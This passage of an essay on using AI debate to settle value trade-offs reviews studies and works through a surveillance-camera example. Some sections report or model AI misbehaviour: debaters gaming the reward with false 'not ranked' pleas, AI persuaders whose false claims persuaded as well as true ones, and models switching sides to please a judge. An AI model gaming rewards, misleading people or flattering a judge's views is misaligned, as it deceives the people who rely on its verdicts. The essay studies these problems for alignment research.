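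Such proposals have to exist before anyone can choose them, and language models may be good at inventing them. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 307 dilemmas, each with two opposing options. About half came from film plots, and the rest were situations an AI system might face in areas such as healthcare or business. The researchers added two alternatives to each dilemma: a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and an option that changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the original options had ignored. People with graduate training wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

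Groups of five people then chose among the four options. They picked one of the two new options about 60% of the time when people had written them and 62% when GPT-5 had. Compromises were the most popular choice overall. But in the film dilemmas about safety and security, people and models rarely chose either kind of new option, so such options may be unpopular in the camera debate too.

Choi and colleagues also had 13 models write alternatives for the dilemmas that people had already tackled. They then compared three of those models with each other and with the people, two writers at a time. These are the shares of comparisons that each writer won:

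| Writer | Compromise: overall | Compromise: feasibility | Changed terms: overall | Changed terms: feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

The models scored much higher than people overall, but GPT-5's most inventive ideas were rated hardly more feasible than people's, and Qwen's were rated less feasible. Two expert reviewers found a similar pattern. For having a clear rule for the trade-off, they gave GPT-5's compromises 88.5 out of 100 and people's 57.8, but for fitting the situation the scores were much closer, at 85.3 and 80.0. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the scores don't measure how well they would work in practice.

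The study also gives a reason for caution about using models as judges. Fifteen models chose the new options 41% of the time when people had written them, but 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options came from different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. But people showed almost no such gap, and Choi and colleagues can't rule out that models favor the way other models write. If so, a debater could persuade a model judge with a compromise that only sounds right. The models' choices also depended on the prompt. In the main prompt, the researchers asked the models to consider whether an option was ethical, was feasible and helped resolve the conflict. With a neutral prompt, all twelve models tested chose the new options less often, by 1 to 13 percentage points.

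In a debate, the opponent could at least dispute a new proposal's scores. Bob could argue that cameras at stations would just move crime elsewhere, and that the proposal's safety score should be 45 instead of 55. At a weight of 0.45, the proposal would then total 59.85 and lose to B. Each new option therefore reopens the factual debate.

### Mapmakers and navigators

Human advisers have already tried this. *Cartography of policy paths* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) proposes that experts on climate change act as mapmakers and leave policymakers to navigate. The experts would show what the world would look like with 1.5, 2 or 3.5 degrees of warming, including the costs, risks and side effects of each path, without recommending a limit. They would choose paths that reflect rival political views, such as support for fast economic growth or for deep cuts in consumption. Politicians would decide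 after a public debate, and the experts would later check what the chosen policy had done.

The proposal differs from the usual division of labour, in which politicians set the goals and experts find the means. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think that division fails because people can't judge a goal without knowing what it takes to reach it. A government might aim to limit warming to two degrees and find that the cheapest route involves growing huge amounts of fuel crops. If that drives up food prices, the government may want to add food security to its goals, or even reconsider the two-degree limit. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also deny that science can be free of values, so they would doubt that anyone could settle the six camera scores without making value judgments.

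Their argument gives judges a reason to look at the map before they commit to a weight. Someone who would have said 0.7 might change their mind on learning that this means cameras everywhere. But a judge who simply likes C can see from the same map that any weight between 0.5 and 2/3 will justify it. One precaution is to ask the swing questions both before and after showing the map. If the answers change, the judge can explain why, and others can see whether the reason concerns the consequences or only the judge's favourite option.

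Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that the IPCC's working group on ways to limit climate change already follows their model to some extent. Its 2014 report compared several levels of ambition without recommending one. They don't measure whether this led to better decisions, and they admit that the mapping takes immense effort and that many governments would prefer not to have their policies examined. AI debaters could probably reduce the effort, but they wouldn't make governments more willing to have their policies examined.

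### Who chooses what goes on the map

Whoever draws the map of values and options decides which ones appear on it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics*, likewise warn that an assessment can bring some policies into consideration while obscuring others.

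Debate offers a partial answer, because each side has a reason to point out what the other has left out. Suppose the cameras would mostly watch a poorer neighbourhood, and Bob asks for a fairness column in which A scores 30, B scores 80 and C scores 50. If fairness gets a fifth of the total weight, and safety and liberty share the rest, C wins only if safety gets more than 62.5% of that remainder, up from 50% before. A judge who gives safety 55% would have chosen C on the old map and should choose B on the new one.

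Bob will propose only values that help B, and Alice only those that help C. Both may omit a value that counts against both options, such as harm to a neighbouring town. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve the people affected in choosing what to map. A city could do this by letting residents add columns before the debate begins.

### Rights that no gain can outweigh

In an additive score, enough of one value can make up for any loss of another. Many people reject this. Someone might hold that the state may never track people it doesn't suspect of anything, however much crime that would prevent. No weight properly represents this belief. Setting w to 0 would protect liberty, but then safety would never count, even in a choice between two options that respect everyone's rights.

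A filter can handle simple cases. The British government guide has officials discard any option that fails a minimum standard before they score the rest. If the city required a liberty score of at least 40, A would drop out, B would still be best at safety weights below 0.5, and C would be best at all weights above that. The filter would therefore change the result only for judges who give safety a weight above 2/3. The debaters could show the map with and without the filter, so that only those judges would have to decide whether the right exists.

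But the filter's result depends on where the minimum is set. A minimum of 15 would let A back in, and a minimum of 70 would exclude C as well. Some people also think a right can be overridden only to prevent a catastrophe, and neither a fixed minimum nor a weighted sum can express that view. To represent it, the debaters would have to offer the judge a different rule for combining the scores and draw a map for that rule too.

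### Too many values to draw

With two values, a map of what each weighting implies is a line with two thresholds. With three values, it is a triangle. Ten values have nine independent weights, which is too many to draw, and trying just five settings for each weight would produce almost two million combinations. Acceptability analysis can summarize these in a few percentages, but only by assuming how likely each weighting is.

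Debaters can shorten the map without that assumption. They can remove any option that never wins, and any value on which the remaining options barely differ, as with the family's equally safe cars. The judge can then give provisional answers to the swing questions, and the debaters can compete to find the smallest change in the weights that would produce a different winner. If Alice says the weight on privacy would have to double, Bob can beat that by showing that a 10% rise in the weight on fairness would be enough. The judge has to check only the last example and doesn't need the rest of the map.

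## What verdict to give when neither option is better

For a judge who accepts every weight on safety from 0.45 to 0.6, neither Bob's option B (no cameras) nor Alice's option C (cameras with a court order) is better. Under the basic rules, the judge must still pick one of the debaters, so training may reinforce the false claim that one option is better. The alternative is to let a debater answer that neither option is better.

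### Pleading that two options can't be compared

Irving and colleagues already allow something similar. They would tell judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could escape any hard question by saying that nobody knows. In their example, Alice pleads ignorance about Bali and Alaska, and Bob can defeat her plea only by naming an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

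They also describe a plea that is easier to check. Alice and Bob are debating who would win a board game with best play, and Alice says the game would go on too long for a 100-move debate to settle it. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her plea fails.

The holiday test is harder to apply because it could be about kinds of advantage or about their sizes. Suppose Bob switches to C and Alice pleads that C and A (cameras everywhere) can't be compared. Bob points to C's 40 extra points of liberty. Alice answers that A has 20 extra points of safety, and that safety and liberty have no common unit. If this answer were enough, a plea would succeed whenever each option was ahead on something, which is true of almost every policy question. But a judge with this range can compare the two advantages, because even when safety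 has a weight of 0.6, the extra safety adds only 12 to A's total, while the extra liberty adds 16 to C's.

A better test would require Alice to name two weights that the judge accepts and that make different options win. Bob could then check her arithmetic or argue that one of her weights is unacceptable. Alice could name 0.45 and 0.6 for B and C, but no such pair exists for A and C.

### Ignorance or parity

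The 2018 paper treats Alice's plea as an admission of ignorance. But if B and C are on a par, in Chang's sense, the judge may know everything about how they compare.

The difference shows when one option improves slightly. Suppose the judge believes there is a correct weight between 0.45 and 0.55, with every weight in that range equally likely. C beats B above 0.5, so the judge is 50% sure C is better. The city then improves C to C+, which scores 62 on both values. C+ beats B at every weight above about 0.467, so the judge is now 83% sure it is better and has a good reason to choose it. If instead every weight from 0.45 to 0.55 is acceptable and none is correct, the improvement doesn't settle the choice, because B still leads by 63 to 62 at a weight of 0.45.

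More time or evidence might give a judge reason to reject a plea of ignorance, but a longer debate about the facts won't help Bob if the options are on a par. A developer would therefore do well to record "can't tell yet" and "not ranked" as separate verdicts.

Judges could ask themselves about C+ to decide which of the two applies, but the test is imperfect because few people would notice a small change in their own confidence. A judge who thought every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely, for example, would go from 50% to only 53% sure after the improvement.

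*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows ties and says they should be common between strong debaters, because a debater who disagrees with a true statement should lose. Such a tie means that both debaters gave the same answer. If B and C aren't ranked, two strong debaters should say so and tie. But if the training data records only the tie, a model can't learn from it whether the options were unranked, equally good or never in dispute.

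### What a successful plea should pay

Whether debaters plead honestly depends on the reward. Suppose a debater gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, while a successful plea of "not ranked" pays 0.5 and a failed one costs 1. When the options really aren't ranked, neither side has the better case, so each debater has roughly an even chance of winning an ordinary debate and expects to earn 0 from it. If p is the chance that the judge accepts the plea, then pleading earns on average:

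0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

This is above 0 when p is more than 2/3, so a debater with an even chance should plead if the plea would succeed more than two times in three.

If a successful plea that neither option is better earns 0.9, it only has to succeed 53% of the time to be worth making. Debaters can argue in almost any policy debate that the values are too dissimilar to rank the options, so if judges accepted that argument slightly more often than not, they would soon hear it in almost every debate. If the reward is 0.1, the plea has to succeed 91% of the time. If the reward is 0, a debater who knows that the options aren't ranked gains nothing by saying so and might as well argue for a false ranking.

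The debater's chance of winning an ordinary debate matters too. This table shows how often a plea must succeed to be worth making:

| Payment for a successful plea | 25% chance of winning | 50% chance of winning | 75% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 91% | never worth it |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | never worth it |
| 0.9 | 26% | 53% | 79% |

Debaters who expect to lose have the most reason to plead. If a debater defending A against C has only a 10% chance of winning, and the reward for an accepted plea is 0.5, that debater should plead even if the judge accepts just one such plea in seven. Doubling the penalty for a failed plea to 2 would help. The debater defending A would then need a 48% chance of acceptance instead of 13%, while the threshold for a debater with an even chance of winning would rise only from 67% to 80%.

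In a zero-sum game, Alice's 0.5 has to come from Bob, which gives him a reason to contest her claim that the options can't be ranked. If the judge gave both of them 0.5, they would both gain by agreeing on that claim, and nobody would test it. If both give "not ranked" as their opening answer, each should get 0.

Irving and colleagues recognise that debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. They add that developers can measure only part of the problem. A developer would notice if Alice pleaded all the time, but might miss a case where she should have pleaded and didn't, if Bob couldn't win by pointing it out. This suggests starting with a generous reward for pleading and lowering it until pleas no longer replace answers. The developer could also add test debates in which one option is better on both values, since no plea should succeed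 there.

### Choosing without a ranking

A verdict of "not ranked" determines the debaters' rewards but not what the city should do. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the city adds option D, which turns the cameras on only during large public events and scores 45 for safety and 74 for liberty.

| Option | Total at w = 0.45 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.6 |
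|---|---|---|---|
| B: no cameras | 63 | 60 | 54 |
| C: court order only | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D: large events only | 60.95 | 59.5 | 56.6 |

The most permissive rule allows any option that no other single option beats at every weight in the range. D passes, because it is ahead of C at 0.45 and ahead of B at 0.6. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which allows only options that are best on at least one acceptable weighting. D fails, because at every weight in the range, B or C has a higher total. Both rules exclude A, which loses to C throughout.

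Levi's rule looks better once the city considers tossing a coin. A fair toss between B and C averages 45 points for safety and 75 for liberty, which is as safe as D and slightly freer. But the city would get either B or C, not the average, and a council that dislikes gambling with people's safety could reasonably prefer D.

The choice of rule also affects how debates should work. If Alice defends D and Bob defends C, the judge will find that the two aren't ranked. To show that D is never best, Bob has to bring in B, which neither of them is defending. A developer who wants to follow Levi would have to let debaters bring in such options.

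Another rule, from Irving and Askell, is to fall back on inaction or further deliberation, though they accept that this isn't always possible. A driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right immediately, even without knowing which is better. Decisions about donor organs allow more time, but the organs deteriorate while people deliberate.

Inaction also favours the status quo. If the city had installed cameras everywhere years ago, doing nothing would keep A, which is worse than C at every acceptable weight. Inaction therefore makes sense only if no available option is better than the status quo. Further deliberation helps most when the problem is ignorance. If the options are on a par, it helps only if people change which weights they accept or, as Chang suggests, commit themselves to an option.

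A lottery is quick and gives both sides a chance. In training, tossing a coin to decide which debater wins gives each an average reward of 0, as a tie does. Wang thinks a random pick is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but often seems inappropriate when much more is at stake. He also points out that a lottery breaks the link between an agent's reasons and its choice, so the agent is less accountable for the result. A council that tossed a coin over the cameras would at least have to explain why it considered both outcomes acceptable.

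A city with time to deliberate should probably discard any option that is worse than another and let people who answer to the residents choose from the rest. A further problem arises only when someone makes several choices in a row, and none of these rules prevents it.

### Trading down one verdict at a time

Suppose the city has adopted C+, and someone proposes replacing it with B. The two aren't ranked, so the judge may choose B. A year later, someone proposes replacing B with C. These aren't ranked either, so the judge may choose C. The city now has 60 points on both values, down from 62, although it never accepted an option worse than the one it had. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could charge the city for returning to C+ and then start again.

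Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent must be able to rank all its options. A common reply is that the agent only needs to refuse anything worse than what it has already given up. The city has given up C+, so it can refuse C and keep B, which isn't worse than C+. So two cities with the same options may have to choose differently, because a city that never had C+ is free to switch from B to C. That seems a minor drawback, since people often take account of what they have turned down.

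But the reply relies on the agent's memory, which AI debate doesn't automatically provide. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. They note that debaters could learn from earlier debates, but that this wouldn't change the best strategy because the rewards are zero-sum. So neither debater is rewarded for protecting the city from a bad sequence of verdicts.

The sequence can happen even when no judge is undecided. Suppose the judge in the first debate gives safety a weight of 0.45 and prefers B to C+, by 63 to 62. The judge in the second debate gives it a weight of 0.6 and prefers C to B, by 60 to 54. Each judge is consistent, but together they leave the city with C, which is worse than C+ on both values. If coin tosses settled both debates, this would happen one time in four.

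The simplest remedy is to give judges a list of the options the city has already turned down. Bob could then block the move from B to C by pointing to C+. This works well for repeated decisions about the same cameras, but less well when the losses are spread over different policies, because in that case nobody turned down a single option that was clearly better. A trained model that answers questions without a debate also won't have this list unless someone supplies it.

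The city could instead narrow its range of weights after each verdict. Choosing B over C+ makes sense only at weights up to about 0.467, and B also beats C at all of those weights, so the city would never make the second trade. Using one fixed weight for every debate would also work. Both remedies are more drastic than keeping a list, because a choice about cameras would also decide other questions where the city might still have accepted either answer.

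### Whether optimisers can recognise a hard choice

All of this assumes that someone notices when options aren't ranked. Wang argues that AI agents can't notice this, because developers design them to find the best option.

An agent with several objectives can combine them into a single score, as the camera rule does once w has a fixed value. One option then scores higher or the two are equal, so the result can never be "not ranked". Alternatively, the agent can list the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A, B and C are all on this list, even though C beats A at every acceptable weight. Wang gives the extreme example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake, which can both be Pareto-optimal although nobody would find the choice hard.

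The list doesn't distinguish unranked options from equally good ones either. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Both are Pareto-optimal, whether a shopper finds them equally good or can't rank them. Measuring the agent's uncertainty doesn't help, because an agent that gives each option a 50% probability might be ignorant, indifferent or facing a hard choice.

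Wang thinks this causes three problems for alignment. He calls the most important one the blockage problem. If people believe that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct, they can't build that belief into an agent that needs exact weights.

The untrustworthiness problem is that people may distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. If the student had found this choice easy, people would have thought there was something wrong with him, and they may feel the same about such a machine. This is probably the weakest of the three problems, since a machine could win people's trust just by sounding torn.

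The unreliability problem is the difficulty of telling a preference from an arbitrary pick, as with Lisbon and Barcelona.

As a remedy, Wang proposes an agent that contains several reward models, each with slightly different weights, and prefers one option to another only if all of them do. He takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. In the camera debate, two reward models with weights of 0.45 and 0.6 would be enough for the agent to pass the small-improvement test. Both rank C above A, but they disagree about whether B or C is better, and they still disagree when C becomes C+. Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested whether it is technically feasible. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

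This remedy builds the range of weights into the machine, so the limitation comes from a particular design, not from AI in general. Choosing the reward models is harder. Models trained on the same data may disagree just because of noise, and an observer can't tell this from a disagreement between acceptable weightings. Someone also has to decide that a weight of 0.6 is acceptable and 0.7 isn't, which is the kind of question the debaters were already arguing about.

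Wang also believes that recognising a hard choice wouldn't be enough for an AI agent to resolve it. People can reconsider their priorities until they prefer one option, but no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives similarly. He is unsure whether developers should try to build agents that can, since they might adopt goals that conflict with people's. A debate judge doesn't need to change its objectives, because it can return the choice to people.

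Wang acknowledges that the argument about optimisers doesn't directly apply to language models, which is what debaters and model judges usually are. A language model can write that a choice is hard, but Wang regards this as a prediction of what a decision-maker would say. In theory, training on labelled examples could teach a model which choices people find incommensurable. He doubts this would work in practice, because few survey respondents could reliably distinguish "incommensurable" from "equal" or "unsure". It is easier to find out how often language models decline to choose.

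### How often people choose the coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked 122 people to each make 15 hypothetical choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. They described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

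In the group that had to choose, the less popular patients got 17% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin instead, they got 11% if we ignore the coin flips and 23% if we count each flip as half a vote for each patient. So many of the people who chose the coin probably leaned towards the more popular patient, though less strongly than the people who chose a patient. A judge who says "not ranked" could also lean towards one option without saying so.

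People may also choose the coin for reasons that have nothing to do with incommensurable values. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that the patients may seem too similar, that both or neither may seem deserving enough, or that each may be better in some respect. They also cite research showing that people often don't want to "play god". Only the case where each patient is better in some respect resembles the choice between B and C. McElfresh and colleagues misread Chang when they associate her idea of parity with options that are too similar to tell apart. In her example, lemon sorbet and apple pie are on a par despite tasting very different.

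When people can't choose to flip a coin, they find other ways to decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of similar choices, eight participants said they had decided some difficult cases on a single important feature. One was torn between a patient who had a dependent and would live for ten years and a patient who had no dependents and would live for twenty. "In a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years," the participant said. Other participants gave each patient points. A model given only the final choice could not detect that the participant who went by years had been undecided.

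### How often models do

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 of these choices, using pairs of patients devised by McElfresh and colleagues. In nine pairs, the patients differed in only one attribute. The other five involved a trade-off, such as a younger patient against one with more dependents. Each model made all 14 choices 60 times. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

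Even when no coin flip was offered, the models' answers were far more uniform than people's. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, while the models ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of this difference is expected, because repeated answers from one model should vary less than answers from many people. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would probably consult a single model repeatedly.

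When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin with other answers: that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. The models could not answer that each patient had a strong claim of a different kind, which would have been the closest to "not ranked".

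The models' priorities may explain part of this. In another experiment, with 28 pairs of patients, both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. People also tended to favour younger patients, but sometimes chose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and was seriously ill. A model that puts one attribute above everything else can always rank two patients who differ in that attribute, so it has few hard choices to recognise.

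Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't make the models better at recognising hard choices. At a high temperature, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin but also often produced gibberish. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the models' memory of earlier questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin for two pairs of patients. But the patients in each of those pairs differed only in how much they drank, so the model had no values to trade against each other.

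### Training a model to be undecided

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller open models on decisions from 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs. They used each person's first 30 decisions for training, 3,960 in total, and the remaining ten for testing. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin. Afterwards, they chose it in a substantial share of cases. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 45% of people's answers to 66%, about as many as a small neural network trained only on this data.

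Training made the models choose the coin more often, but usually in the wrong cases. When they chose it, the person had chosen a patient more than 60% of the time. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

The test was difficult because people are undecided about different pairs and the models learned from everyone's answers together. Dickerson and colleagues therefore also gave larger models 20 decisions from one person and asked them to predict that person's other 20. This brought little consistent improvement, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 48% to 44%. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's 20 decisions, got 76% right, so the decisions did contain a pattern, but the language models mostly failed to pick it up from the prompt.

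A judge model with this weakness would give debaters a reason to make false pleas and withhold true ones. Suppose it accepts a quarter of all pleas, regardless of the options. With a reward of 0.5 for an accepted plea and a penalty of 1 for a rejected one, pleading earns −0.625 on average. Alice and Bob each have an even chance of winning a debate over B and C, so they expect 0 from an ordinary debate and would never plead, although their plea would be true. A debater defending A against C with a 10% chance of winning would expect −0.8 from an ordinary debate, and so would plead every time, although the plea would be false.

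If people decide which weights are acceptable, though, the judge model doesn't have to sense that a choice is hard. It only needs to check whether the same option wins at both ends of the range. It would then accept the plea for B and C and reject it for A and C. Only the limits of the range would still depend on human judgment, but a debater who can move those limits can still make a false plea succeed.

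## Whether argument improves a judge's weights

Suppose the judge in the camera debate starts with a weight of 0.48 on safety, so option B (no cameras) wins. After hearing Alice and Bob argue, the judge says 0.52, and option C (cameras with a court order) wins instead. Someone who wants debaters to argue over weights will say Alice corrected the judge, while someone who wants to leave the weights to the judge will say she only pushed the judge towards her side. They can agree about every word of the transcript and still disagree about this.

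On a factual question, a researcher could count how many judges ended up with the right answer, but there is no answer key for a weight such as 0.52. Researchers can instead look at how judges behave afterwards, since a judge who has understood something new should behave differently from one who has merely given in to a good speaker.

### Four tests that need no answer key

A corrected weight should stay about the same when the presentation changes. The judge should say roughly 0.52 whether the city reports crimes prevented or crimes still committed, and whichever debater spoke last. Most people's weights will vary a little, so we should measure whether they vary less after a debate than before it.

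The new weight should also last. Researchers can ask the judge again after a week and after several months, without mentioning the earlier answer. A judge who has gone back to 0.48 by then was probably reacting to Alice's delivery, but may have forgotten a good reason.

The change should also carry over to parallel cases. Keeping phone location records for a year beats deleting them daily only if safety has a weight above 0.5, the same threshold at which C overtakes B. So a judge who has moved to 0.52 should want to keep the records. If the judge still prefers daily deletion and can't name a relevant difference, Alice has changed a verdict about cameras without changing how much the judge cares about safety.

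Lastly, the judge should still endorse the new weight after hearing the best case against it, ideally from a debater who was not in the first exchange. This test comes closest to the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell want debate to aim for.

A fanatic who gives safety a weight of 0.95 could pass all four tests, so passing them doesn't make a weight right. The tests are more useful for comparing procedures. If judges do better on them after a debate than after a one-sided speech or an hour of thinking alone, argument probably corrects some error in their weights. It probably doesn't if the debate changes their weights a lot but they do no better on the tests.

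Researchers could also grade the judge's reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) uses a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. When Zhu and Lazar asked language models to write such lists, three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Performance depended heavily on the method of asking, and one small model covered 81% when it wrote a list but scored only 54% on its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas. A judge who can name more of the relevant considerations after a debate has learned something. But a list can't show which of two judges weighed the considerations better, because both could name the same twenty and still give safety different weights, such as 0.48 and 0.52.

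### What people's weights are like before a debate

Argument can help most when people's weights contain a mistake that someone can point out, such as adjusting too little for how far the options differ on a value. How much a value should count in a choice depends on that difference, which is why swing weighting is based on the gap between the worst and best outcomes. When Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) changed the range of outcomes and asked people how important each attribute was, people adjusted their answers much less than they should have. Gregory Fischer (1995) compared several ways of asking and found that people's answers changed least with the range when they simply rated importance, and most when they had to trade one attribute against another.

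The mistake can be large. Suppose a judge rates the liberty swing at 100 and the safety swing at 60 when safety runs from 30 to 80, which gives safety a weight of about 0.46. The city then replaces the options with others on which safety runs only from 50 to 60, while liberty keeps its old range. The safety swing is now a fifth as big, so the judge should rate it 12. A judge who ignores the new range and repeats 60 raises safety's weight to about 0.81 without having changed their mind. Bob could explain this mistake in two sentences, and Alice would probably have no honest rebuttal.

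Some people object to giving a weight at all. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) had people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Many were outraged that he would weigh a child against money. Even when he saved the boy, they thought worse of him if he had taken a long time to decide. When he instead had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him if he had taken a long time. Tetlock calls the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one.

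A resident who regards freedom from surveillance as sacred may react the same way when asked how many points of liberty a point of safety is worth. The refusal might be a reflex, or a considered belief in a right that no gain can outweigh. In a 2003 review, Tetlock reported that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as tragic or routine. Sometimes this is manipulation. But if the hospital's million dollars would have saved three other children, the speaker is pointing out a loss that people had overlooked. Whether the speaker corrected or tricked them therefore depends on the factual question of whether those three children exist.

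The most awkward findings for both sides come from Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012). They gave 160 volunteers a survey of moral opinions on a trick clipboard. After a person had rated each statement, the clipboard secretly replaced two statements with their opposites and left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the state should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism now appeared to have agreed that it should be forbidden. The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. About 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and about half argued without reservation for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

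In a 2018 experiment on political opinions, Strandberg and colleagues falsely attributed answers to participants. When asked about the same issues a week later, participants had shifted their attitudes towards those answers, and more so if they had also given arguments for them.

So a judge's starting weight may not be a settled conviction that debaters could damage. But these results also make two of the four tests easier to pass than they look. A judge may sincerely endorse 0.52 only because they believe it is their own view, and a trick may have caused a shift that lasts a week. Asking judges to defend their new weights could even make them more committed to a mistake. A fair version of the endorsement test would show the judge both weights, with the reasons for each, without revealing which one the judge gave last.

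### How far a persuasive AI system can move people

Experiments on persuasion suggest how far to expect argument to move a judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved people about 8 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system.

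The systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up.

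Most of the movement didn't last. The researchers contacted the participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 rated the policies a second time. The effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. By the test of stability, these conversations mostly moved people's views without correcting them. That judgment may be too harsh, though, since people also forget much of what they learn from a good lecture.

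AI debate differs from these conversations in ways that should help the judge. In the conversations, a single persuader faced no opponent and made claims about fact as well as value. Alice would face Bob, who could write just as fast. And if the judge has already accepted all six scores, Alice can't win by making more claims about crime. She would have to rely on comparisons, stories and appeals to principle. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, so the 12.9 points may overstate or understate how far Alice could shift a weight by other means.

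### Debates with no right answer

Most debate experiments avoid questions of value because researchers can't score the verdicts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used such questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a pupil who has had a hard time and needs to pass. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The four models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged.

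Before some debates, a model could choose which side to defend. The researchers told it about a judge whose character clashed with its answer. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, was told the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge. The two OpenAI models switched more often before debating an opponent, and the other two before advising the judge alone.

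If debaters can choose their sides, both may pick the option that suits the judge's existing weights, and neither will challenge those weights. Assigning the sides would prevent this, but one debater would have to defend an option it would not have chosen.

Speaking second was a large advantage in one format, where the second debater could answer the first debater's latest argument and always had the last word. If order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145 of the 290 debates between each pair of models, but in five of the six pairs it won far more than chance would explain. A judge whose verdict depends on who spoke last fails the test of consistency across framings. In the other format, both debaters wrote at the same time and the judge saw their arguments in both orders. This removes the second speaker's advantage, but the judge is still sensitive to order.

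The models were also more persuasive when they defended their own answers. Carro and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which are used in chess and in which a higher number means a better chance of winning. They gave each model one rating for debates where it argued for the answer it had given beforehand and another for debates where it argued against that answer. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for their own answer, and the same pattern appeared when a model advised the judge without an opponent. They take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

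On a subjective question, though, a model can argue sincerely for an answer that isn't true. Its answer about the cheating pupil reflects its training, and another company's training might have produced a different one. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of a model that leans towards safety. Alice argues sincerely for C, Bob argues for B against his inclination, and Alice wins more often. The judge's weight then moves towards the developer's, and the errors don't average out because they go the same way in every debate.

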